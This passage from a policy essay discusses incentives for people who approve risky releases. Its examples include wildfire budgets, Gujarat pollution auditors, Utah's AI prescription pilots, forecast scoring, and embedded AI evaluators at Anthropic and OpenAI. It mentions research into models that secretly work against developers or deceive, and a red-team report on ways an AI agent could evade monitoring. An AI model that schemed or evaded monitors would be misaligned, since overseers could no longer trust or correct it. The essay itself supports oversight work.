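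Thompson, Calkin and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Approach to Wildland Fire Budgetary Planning* (2013), found that extra suppression still cost a local manager effectively nothing, because national accounts paid for most of it. They thought a firefighting budget alone might not persuade managers to thin forests before a fire, so they proposed a form of insurance. Each national forest would pay a yearly premium based on its expected firefighting costs. Thinning, or letting harmless fires burn, would lower the premium, and managers could spend the savings on other work. But Thompson and colleagues warned that a manager about to change posts may not care about next year's premium, and that the full change could take a decade.

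Congress instead created another national fund. Under a 2018 law, the Forest Service and the Interior Department can draw on a reserve once their regular suppression money runs out, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund Fact Sheet* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the extra money is available every year through fiscal 2027 and that the maximum rises annually. Unspent money carries over, but it stays in the national fund, so a local manager who spends less gains nothing from it.

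The agencies do give credit for some burned land, in acres instead of dollars, by counting it towards the area they have treated to reduce fuel. In 2025, wildfires accounted for 867,764 of the 3,006,372 acres that the Forest Service reported, or 29%, according to the Forest Service and Department of the Interior's *Summary of Federal Wildland Fire Fuels Management Accomplishments*. The year before, the share was 10%. This credit lets managers report a benefit from a fire they let burn, but it doesn't penalize them for suppressing one.

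Credit by the acre also encourages generous counting. Wildfire Today describes a 173-acre project in California that the Forest Service reported as 416 acres of treatment. Workers had pruned all 173 acres, piled wood on all 173, chipped it on 52 and burned piles on 18, and the agency added the four figures together. The temptation to count this way would have been stronger if each acre had also brought in money.

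### What fire managers think would change their decisions

Franz and Edgeley (2024), in *Bucking the suppression status quo*, asked wildfire professionals in Arizona and New Mexico what would lead them to use more managed fire. Of the 118 people invited, 13 completed the survey. Participants first suggested incentives, which the researchers merged into a list of 25. Participants then rated the likely impact of each from 1 to 5, saw a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and rated the list again. This method, called a Delphi survey, lets people reconsider without a senior colleague dominating the discussion.

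The researchers counted an incentive as agreed if the ratings were close together in at least one round and their spread didn't change significantly between rounds. Twelve incentives passed:

| Type | Incentives on which participants agreed |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Praise from agency leaders for a successful managed fire |
| Targets | Credit towards the regional fuel-treatment target for acres burned in managed fires; the same credit for any wildfire |
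| Public support | Backing from local elected officials before a fire; media coverage and public education |
| Legal | Liability cover for decision makers; adequate environmental reviews; credit for acres burned even without such a review |
| Money | Funding for public understanding; funding for smoke monitoring; higher pay overall; bonuses for using local partners |

Participants also agreed on the value of their agency's backing before a fire, but their ratings changed too much between rounds for the researchers to call the agreement stable.

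According to the abstract, financial rewards for successful use of managed fire were among the incentives participants thought would have the most impact, but the results don't show agreement on that. Bonuses for success are not among the 12 incentives that passed the test for agreement, and the only bonus that did rewards the use of local partners. Franz and Edgeley's 2025 journal version repeats the claim and reports the same 12. Some participants may still have rated bonuses for success highly, because the test measures how close the ratings were, not how high. For example, funding to monitor the effects of fires also failed the test, though over two-thirds of participants expected it to have at least a significant impact.

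Thirteen people from one region can't represent all fire managers, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in managed fire. Their answers are also untested predictions about what would change behaviour. Still, several of the incentives they chose would cost an agency little, including praise from leaders and credit for acres. Of the incentives listed, credit for acres is also the most similar to Donovan and Brown's payment for burned land.

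### Charging AI approvers for delay, or for harm

An organisation could penalise an AI approver for delay in the same way, but whether it should depends on whether the approver already leans towards approval or delay. In the earlier example, the right threshold for both the hospital manager and the developer's reviewer was about 9%. The manager expected to lose 20 units from a wrong approval and 0.1 from a wrong delay, while the reviewer expected to lose 2 and 1. Now suppose each organisation adds 1.9 units to the expected penalty for a wrong delay.

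| Person | Highest risk accepted before the charge | Highest risk accepted after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital manager | 0.5% | 9% |
| Reviewer at an AI developer | 33% | 59% |

The charge corrects the manager's threshold exactly, but it makes the reviewer, who was already far too lenient, willing to approve systems that will probably do serious harm. The reviewer needs a heavier penalty for wrong approvals instead.

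The hospital can estimate its charge by having the tool read scans without showing clinicians its answers. Staff can then compare the tool's readings with later diagnoses and count the cancers it would have caught. They should also count its mistakes, or the charge will exaggerate what patients lose by waiting. Showing the manager a monthly figure may be enough without any penalty, since the manager presumably cares about patients.

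A lenient developer overlooks harm that is slow or thinly spread. If poor financial advice from a chatbot costs each of 10 million users $5 a year, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone loses enough to complain. The developer therefore has to look for such harm. For example, it could give a new version to some users a few months before the rest, compare how the two groups fare, and add the result to the record of the release, even if the reviewer has since moved on.

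A developer could also apply Donovan and Brown's budget to the product teams that take risks. Fire managers overused suppression because they didn't have to pay for it, and a product team may take too much risk because it doesn't bear the harm to society. The company could give each team a yearly allowance of expected harm. If serious harm to society counted as 99 units, a release with a 1% risk would use 0.99 units of the allowance and a release with a 5% risk would use 4.95. With an allowance of 5 units, the team could release five models at 1% risk or one at 5%. A team that wanted more launches would have a reason to pay for better safeguards.

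This allowance has the same weakness as the fire budget. If executives grant extra risk whenever a launch is important, teams will learn to ignore the limit. Carrying over unused allowance is also more dangerous here, because a team could accumulate it for years and use it all on one reckless release. The company would therefore need a separate limit for each release. The reviewer's estimate determines how much of the allowance a launch uses, so the team has a strong reason to press for a lower estimate.

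### Reporting both mistakes together

AI developers' documentation for new models often gives two error rates, one for harmful answers and one for refusals of harmless requests. Neither means much without the other, because a model could bring the first to zero by refusing every request, or the second to zero by answering every request.

A medical pilot in Utah provides an example of such figures for an AI that makes approval decisions itself. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians who checked those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is 720 recommendations to renew per 1,000 requests, with physicians disagreeing with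 about 65 of them.

Those 65 are possible wrong approvals. Wrong delays occurred wherever one of the other 280 patients should have had a prescription renewed. If physicians would have renewed half of those 280 prescriptions, 140 patients would have gone without a suitable renewal or had to seek it elsewhere. Needless refusals would then outnumber disputed renewals by more than two to one, though a refusal may do less harm than a dangerous renewal.

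The sample was small, and the physicians who checked it worked for Doctronic, so they may have been inclined to agree with its product. The state has begun an independent review.

A company can report on its own approval process in the same way. If it discovers two wrong approvals and two wrong delays in one year, the equal counts don't show that its process is balanced, because it may be much better at noticing one kind of mistake than the other, and the two kinds don't do equal harm.

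| Mistake | Number discovered | Chance of discovery | Likely number | Cost of each | Likely total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | 2 | 40% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong delay | 2 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The report should therefore include the likely total costs as well as the counts. These totals don't prove that the approver was too lenient, because even a perfect approver would sometimes approve a harmful system or hold a safe one. The closest decisions are better evidence. If ten systems narrowly passed and one did serious harm, approving them cost 20 units, whereas holding all ten would have cost about 9. The approver's threshold for acceptable risk would then look too high, although one harmful system in ten could easily be bad luck. Several years of decisions would give a clearer answer.

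Wrong delays take more effort to count. A company can look at held systems it later released without changes, or give a held system to a small group under close supervision. It doesn't need to find every case. In the radiology example, learning of about a quarter of the cancers the AI helped catch was enough to reverse the decision.

Publishing only one of the two figures can create the bias the report should correct. A company that publishes only its harmful releases gives its approvers a reason to delay, while publishing only late launches encourages haste, as the drug-review deadlines do.

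### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

A charge for delay or for harm helps only if the organisation knows which way its reviewers lean. Scoring their forecasts doesn't require that knowledge, because it rewards an honest estimate in either direction. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a reviewer gives an event a probability f, the score is

$$(f-o)^2$$

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two reviewers answer four questions about the first month after a release:

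| Event | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users find a way around a safeguard | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| The system deletes a file without permission | 30% | 50% | No |
| The company has to switch off a feature | 10% | 50% | No |
| Outside testers report a new flaw | 60% | 50% | Yes |

The first reviewer scores 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, an average of 0.075. The second answers 50% to everything, which is safe but uninformative, and gets a worse score of 0.25 every time.

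Reviewers can't expect to improve their scores by shading their answers. If a reviewer believes the probability is p but writes f, the score they should expect is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes. The second is smallest when f equals p, so an honest reviewer gets the best expected score. A reviewer who exaggerates a risk to avoid blame, or plays it down to please the launch team, does worse on average.

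But the penalty for understating the risk of a rare event is tiny. A reviewer who believes a risk is 10% but reports 3% worsens their expected score by only 0.0049. If the approval threshold is 5%, reporting 3% means the system is released instead of held, and a slightly worse score is unlikely to outweigh pressure from a product team.

Luck can also hide the difference. Suppose 50 releases each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and one reviewer writes 1% every time while another writes 0%. There is about a 60% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the reviewer who wrote 0% gets a perfect score and beats the one who was right. A logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite for writing 0% for something that happens. But it still can't expose the careless reviewer until a disaster occurs.

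Companies should therefore score reviewers' forecasts of more common events that tend to come before a disaster, such as a successful attack on a safeguard during testing, because the outcomes are known within weeks. A reviewer who predicts these events well may still misjudge the chance of a disaster, so the scores are better evidence of how careful the reviewer is in general than of how accurate any single disaster estimate is. For the disaster itself, the company can compare the independent estimates in the decision record and ask anyone whose estimate is far from the rest to explain it.

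If a reviewer predicts that a model would do serious harm and the company holds it back, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Overcautious reviewers could therefore avoid being scored on the cases where they are most often wrong. To prevent this, some of the questions should have an answer whether or not the company releases the model. For example, a reviewer could predict whether an outside team will defeat the safeguards within a week, and the company could then run that test on every model.

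### Utah's acne pilot and staged release

Reports and scores make an approver's mistakes visible after the decision, but a staged release can reveal harms and benefits while the approver can still change course. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. For patients up to the 500th, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

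Doctronic's pilot, which covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, has longer stages. Physicians check the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The longer stages make sense because a mistake with a heart or diabetes drug can do more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

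Stages help when they remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Limiting a release to 1% of users cuts both to about a hundredth, so on its own it leaves the approval threshold unchanged. Physician review raises the threshold because it removes much of the harm and little of the benefit. With the earlier costs of 99 for a wrong approval and 1 for a wrong delay, physicians who catch nine in ten dangerous prescriptions reduce the 99 to about 10 and raise the threshold from 1% to about 9%.

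The other advantage of a limited release is that it can reveal flaws before everyone has the system. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, with the same costs of 99 and 1. Releasing it to everyone has an expected cost of 4.95, and holding it back permanently has an expected cost of 0.95. The approver could first give it to 1% of users for a tenth of its useful life. If this trial finds 90% of flaws, the expected cost falls to about 0.63, including the cost of the delay for everyone else, so the approver can accept a system that would otherwise deserve rejection.

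In this example, however, the trial is better than holding the system back only if it finds more than about 84% of flaws. If it finds 10%, the expected cost is about 4.5, nearly as high as the cost of releasing the system to everyone at once.

A few hundred patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. The table assumes that physicians notice every serious error and have seen none so far. The middle column gives the highest error rate that would still produce no serious errors one time in 20.

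| Patients without a serious error | Error rate that is still plausible | Chance of having seen a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

A system that makes serious errors in 3% of cases could still get through its first 100 patients without one. That error rate might be tolerable while a physician checks every prescription, but not once most go out unchecked. Stages that end after a set number of patients can also miss slow harm, because a popular service could reach its 500th patient before the first 100 have finished their treatment. An approver should set a minimum time for each stage as well as a number of patients, and decide in advance which results would prevent the next stage from starting.

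The pilot should count benefits too. Patients who never see a doctor about their acne don't appear in any clinic's records, so the harm they suffer from a delay is almost invisible. The service starts at $4.99 a month, and some of its users may have had no affordable alternative. If Nolla asked new patients whether they would otherwise have gone untreated, the state could roughly estimate how many people would go without treatment if the pilot stopped.

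People who judge a pilot may not weigh the harms of continuing it and stopping it equally. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The company's five-month results didn't come out until May. The board may have been right to worry, since physicians disputed 9% of the recommended renewals. But a licensing board hears much more about patients harmed by bad prescriptions than about patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment.

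The terms of the Nolla pilot also divide the blame. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, and the state says it is not endorsing or approving the company's use of AI. Patients whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. Nolla therefore still has a strong reason to be careful, while state officials have some protection if a reasonable experiment goes wrong. That protection may make officials more willing to allow experiments, but also less careful about which ones they allow.

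An organisation that copies this design must decide what happens when a stage ends and nobody acts. At an overcautious hospital, the tool should move to the next stage automatically if it has met the agreed standard, unless someone gives a written reason to wait. At a developer that releases too readily, the system should stay at its current stage until a reviewer confirms in writing that it has passed. By the end of a stage, customers may depend on the system and the sales team may have promised it to others, so the developer should also name in advance someone with the authority to move it back a stage.

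## Choosing, paying and protecting reviewers

Decision records and forecast scores are of little use if reviewers expect to lose their jobs, or their next contract, for giving an unwelcome answer. Reviewers' honesty can depend heavily on who picks them, who pays them and who checks their work. When researchers changed these arrangements for pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

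### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost around $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

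Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, which they chose at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
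- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower.

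Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation. Honest reports changed what factories did only where someone was likely to act on them. An AI reviewer's honest report will also achieve little if the approver can ignore it without consequences.

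Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the package mattered most, because they introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They added the bonus for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution at the plants under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus helped, although another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

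They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they counted only part of what factories spent on reducing pollution. The experiment also lasted just two years, and the engineers who repeated the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

An AI reviewer's work is harder to check than a chimney measurement, which an engineer can repeat ten days later, because nobody can remeasure a 2% chance of disaster. A developer could at least have a second team repeat a random fifth of a reviewer's tests. It could also plant a known flaw in a test version of a model and see whether the reviewer reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme.

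### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Embedded evaluators see more because they can examine how the company trains and uses its models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

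A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has sent six people for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

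The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come mainly from Sizov's (2026) article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which quotes Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, records and researchers |
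| Company's power over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions |
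| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed but still welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in. Anthropic gives some evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish than others.

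### Who appoints and dismisses the reviewer

A manager who wants to launch a product should not be able to fire the person who reviews it. Giving that power to the board or an outside body makes wrong approvals less likely, because the reviewer can recommend a hold without risking their job. It also makes wrong delays more likely, because an overcautious reviewer becomes harder to remove. Reviewers employed by the company can sometimes stop a launch anyway, as OpenAI's researchers seem to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, but relying on them can fail badly, as it did with Boeing's certifiers.

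Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Banks can't send those examiners away, but SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges also pointed to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties can make an evaluator more lenient even when no money changes hands. Random assignment would help only if some of the available evaluators had no such ties.

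Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and each would need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where getting to know a client is expensive. An outside body could, for example, assign each developer an evaluator who serves for three years and can be dismissed only for misconduct or a security breach.

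### Who pays, and for what

Even a small launch bonus can do a lot of damage. The imaginary reviewer at a developer expected to lose 2 units from a wrong approval and 1 from a wrong delay, which gave an approval threshold of 33% when about 9% would have been right. Suppose this reviewer also gets a bonus worth half a unit whenever a model launches. The bonus lowers the loss from a wrong approval to 1.5 and raises the loss from a wrong delay to the same amount, so the threshold rises to 50%.

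Shares have a similar effect if a launch tends to raise their price. They can also make a reviewer more careful, since a scandal would lower the price, but only if people trace the harm to the company before the reviewer sells. Banning launch bonuses and shares for reviewers makes wrong approvals less likely and wrong delays somewhat more likely. In this example, the ban would still leave the threshold at 33%, because the reviewer would have the same reasons to avoid annoying colleagues.

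Anthropic says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. But if donors give because they worry about AI, an evaluator might find it easier to raise money after reporting a danger than after reporting none.

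Goodfire's independence is less clear. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still help OpenAI build safer models, but outsiders should treat its findings more like a supplier's than an auditor's.

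A developer could instead adopt the Gujarat fee structure, paying reviewers a flat fee that covers a thorough review and a bonus for accuracy. A bonus for accurate forecasts, scored as in the previous section, doesn't favour release or delay, whereas paying for each flaw found would encourage false alarms.

### Who may publish

When reviewers can publish, a wrong approval is more likely to become public, and the approver has more to lose. Reviewers usually study risks, so publication mostly discourages wrong approvals and may encourage wrong delays. But a published finding that the risk is low can help an approver defend a release.

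METR has worked as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research. An embedded evaluator can evidently disagree with its host in public, at least on a point like this.

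Readers could not fully judge the evidence for themselves, though. In a related report from the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing such details could increase the danger the report was about. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing.

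For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it described in October limited redactions to narrow categories. The work had begun in August, so it may have run under earlier terms. METR's next few reports should show whether the narrower terms make a difference. In the spring, METR had assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

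Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers should make the evidence itself public, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can verify a company's cash against its bank statements, but an evaluator judging whether a model might resist control has no comparable standard, so two experts could reach different conclusions from the same data. If the data stay secret, other researchers can't find out which expert is right. If Cotra is right, a developer should probably have to justify each redaction, even when it and the evaluator trust each other.

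OpenAI's rule about conversations is especially important for detecting pressure on reviewers. An employee might tell Apollo, without a document to prove it, that a manager had asked for a softer risk estimate. OpenAI would have to confirm the story before Apollo could publish it. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since it prevents an evaluator from publishing rumours or an employee's misunderstanding. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

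### Who can overrule a hold

Neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors can stop a release, and executives can also overrule their own staff. If the executive who overrules a hold had to sign a statement of reasons, it would be easier to assign blame.

Suppose the executive has the same incentives as the imaginary reviewer, who would take 10% of the blame for a wrong approval. If a signature raised the executive's share to 50%, the expected loss from a wrong approval would rise from 2 to 10. The expected loss from a wrong delay would stay at 1, so the threshold would fall from 33% to about 9%, the right level in this example.

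The same rule would make the overcautious hospital manager even more cautious, by adding to the blame for a wrong approval. Requiring a signature on each hold wouldn't help much, because everyone already knows who made the decision. If the hospital published a list of the tools it was holding back, and this raised the chance of discovering a wrong delay from 1% to 20%, the manager's expected loss from a wrong delay would rise from 0.1 to 2. The expected loss from a wrong approval is 20, so the threshold would be about 9%.

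A signature is useful only if the person who signs makes the decision. If a junior executive signs for a launch that the chief executive has already promised to investors, the rule protects the chief executive from blame. The signed statement should therefore name everyone who asked for the hold to end.

### Audits and whistleblower protection

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls for doing so. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models. The auditor also gets access to unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according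 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

Developers in the Illinois system choose and pay their own auditors, which is the weakness Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill barred any other financial interest between the two and any fee that depends on the results. But a developer that dislikes this year's report may be able to hire a more agreeable auditor next year. A well-known auditor may resist pressure to be lenient because it has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they warn that in the United States, reputation has not kept financial reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

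The state may see little of what the auditor finds. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The audit also concerns compliance, so a developer whose safety framework requires little could pass while releasing models it should hold back. The audit should reduce wrong approvals that result from broken rules, but it will add some paperwork to sound releases and gives nobody a reason to look for wrong delays.

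Whistleblower laws protect reviewers more directly. According to Wilson Sonsini, California's law lets covered employees sue a developer that retaliates against them, ask a court to stop the retaliation, and recover their legal fees. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it fits reviewers well. It may not cover embedded evaluators, because the developer doesn't employ them.

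These protections raise the chance that someone will discover a dangerous release. They do less for a reviewer whose manager stops inviting them to meetings, because such retaliation is hard to prove. Because they apply to warnings about danger or lawbreaking, they would probably not help an employee who revealed that the company was needlessly withholding a useful medical model.

In Illinois, large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. A manager therefore can't easily hide a complaint, and the directors will learn of it even if the employee never goes to the press.

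### An internal audit team

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued that AI developers should have a team that continually assesses how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. A central aim was to let directors hear about problems without relying on executives. The team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Banks and many other large companies already have such teams.

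An internal auditor would check, for example, whether staff had run the tests they said they had, or whether managers had pressed a reviewer to change an estimate. The auditor would not usually decide whether to release a model. Schuett acknowledged that an internal audit team would cost money and slow some work, that there was little evidence on how well internal audit achieves its aims, and that the team's success would depend on the people in it. An audit team that relied on the chief executive for its budget and promotions would be in much the same position as Boeing's certifiers.

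Illinois has since adopted parts of the idea in its audits and its quarterly summaries for directors, and the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI already have some role in overseeing risk. But company staff still write most of what the directors read. An internal audit team could check that material all year, whereas the Illinois auditor must report only once a year and Transluce will leave after six weeks.

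### When independence makes a reviewer too cautious

Most of these changes help a reviewer who wants to recommend a hold, but they could make an overcautious reviewer even more cautious. Suppose an outside reviewer has no stake in any release and expects to lose 2 units from a wrong approval and nothing from a wrong delay. Then b in the threshold formula is zero, and so is the threshold. A reviewer who thought only about blame would reject every system that carried any risk. If the reviewer expected to lose 0.05 units from a wrong delay, the threshold would be about 2.4%, still far below 9%.

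Real reviewers also care about being right and about the people a system would help. METR could have protected itself by calling every risk serious, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This suggests that an independent reviewer won't necessarily exaggerate risks, though one report can't show whether METR is too cautious in general.

Excess caution matters more when the reviewer has more power. While METR can only advise, an exaggerated warning may cause Anthropic some embarrassment and a few weeks of extra testing. If a law gave METR a veto, the final decision would pass from executives who gain from a release to evaluators who don't. The result might be too many wrong delays instead of too many wrong approvals. The more power an independent reviewer has, the more important it is that someone checks their decisions to delay a release.

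The Gujarat experiment offers no direct evidence about overcautious reviewers, because auditors there tended to err in the factories' favour. But its repeat measurements could have exposed an auditor who overstated pollution as easily as one who understated it. Grading reviewers' decisions on AI systems without showing the graders the outcomes could also expose errors in both directions. A reviewer who kept holding back systems that the graders would have released would then have to explain why.

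The body that appoints reviewers could also include people who would be harmed by delay. For a hospital's diagnostic tool, these might be patients on the waiting list. For a model with advanced cyber skills, they might be the people who defend hospitals and power grids against attack. They should not be customers or partners chosen by the developer, since such people may share its interest in a launch.

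### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Outside evaluators can have a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays them. Access to an unreleased model lets them do better research, attract staff and influence what the company does. If a company can decline to renew that access, an evaluator may soften a report to keep it.

Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 100 units and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. Publishing the harsh report would mean an expected loss of 30 units. Softening it would carry a 10% chance of being found out, which would damage the evaluator's reputation by 200 units. That is an expected loss of 20 units, so a purely self-interested evaluator would soften the report. If a second evaluator checked a fifth of such reports and always noticed the softening, the chance of discovery would rise to at least 20% and the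 expected loss to at least 40 units, so the first evaluator would do better to publish the harsh report.

An evaluator may also have an honest reason to be tactful. A mild report may seem justified if the evaluator expects to prevent more harm by continuing to work with the company for the next five years than by publishing one harsh report. But it can repeat this argument every year, and readers who see only the mild reports can't tell whether the company deserved them.

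METR's experience at OpenAI is mildly reassuring evidence that a company will keep working with a reviewer that publicly criticises it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October 2026, described several ways that an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also revealed that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs, and it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors less than a month after the report. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure that autumn, and dropping a critic would have looked bad. A company might be more willing to drop a smaller evaluator that few journalists had heard of.

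Before the evaluator writes anything, a developer could guarantee access for a fixed term, which would remove much of the incentive. The developer should also publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early or doesn't renew it. Even then, it could quietly punish evaluators by answering their questions slowly or leaving them out of meetings. Evaluators should therefore keep a log of what they asked for, when they got it and what the developer refused. They should have the right to publish it with their report.
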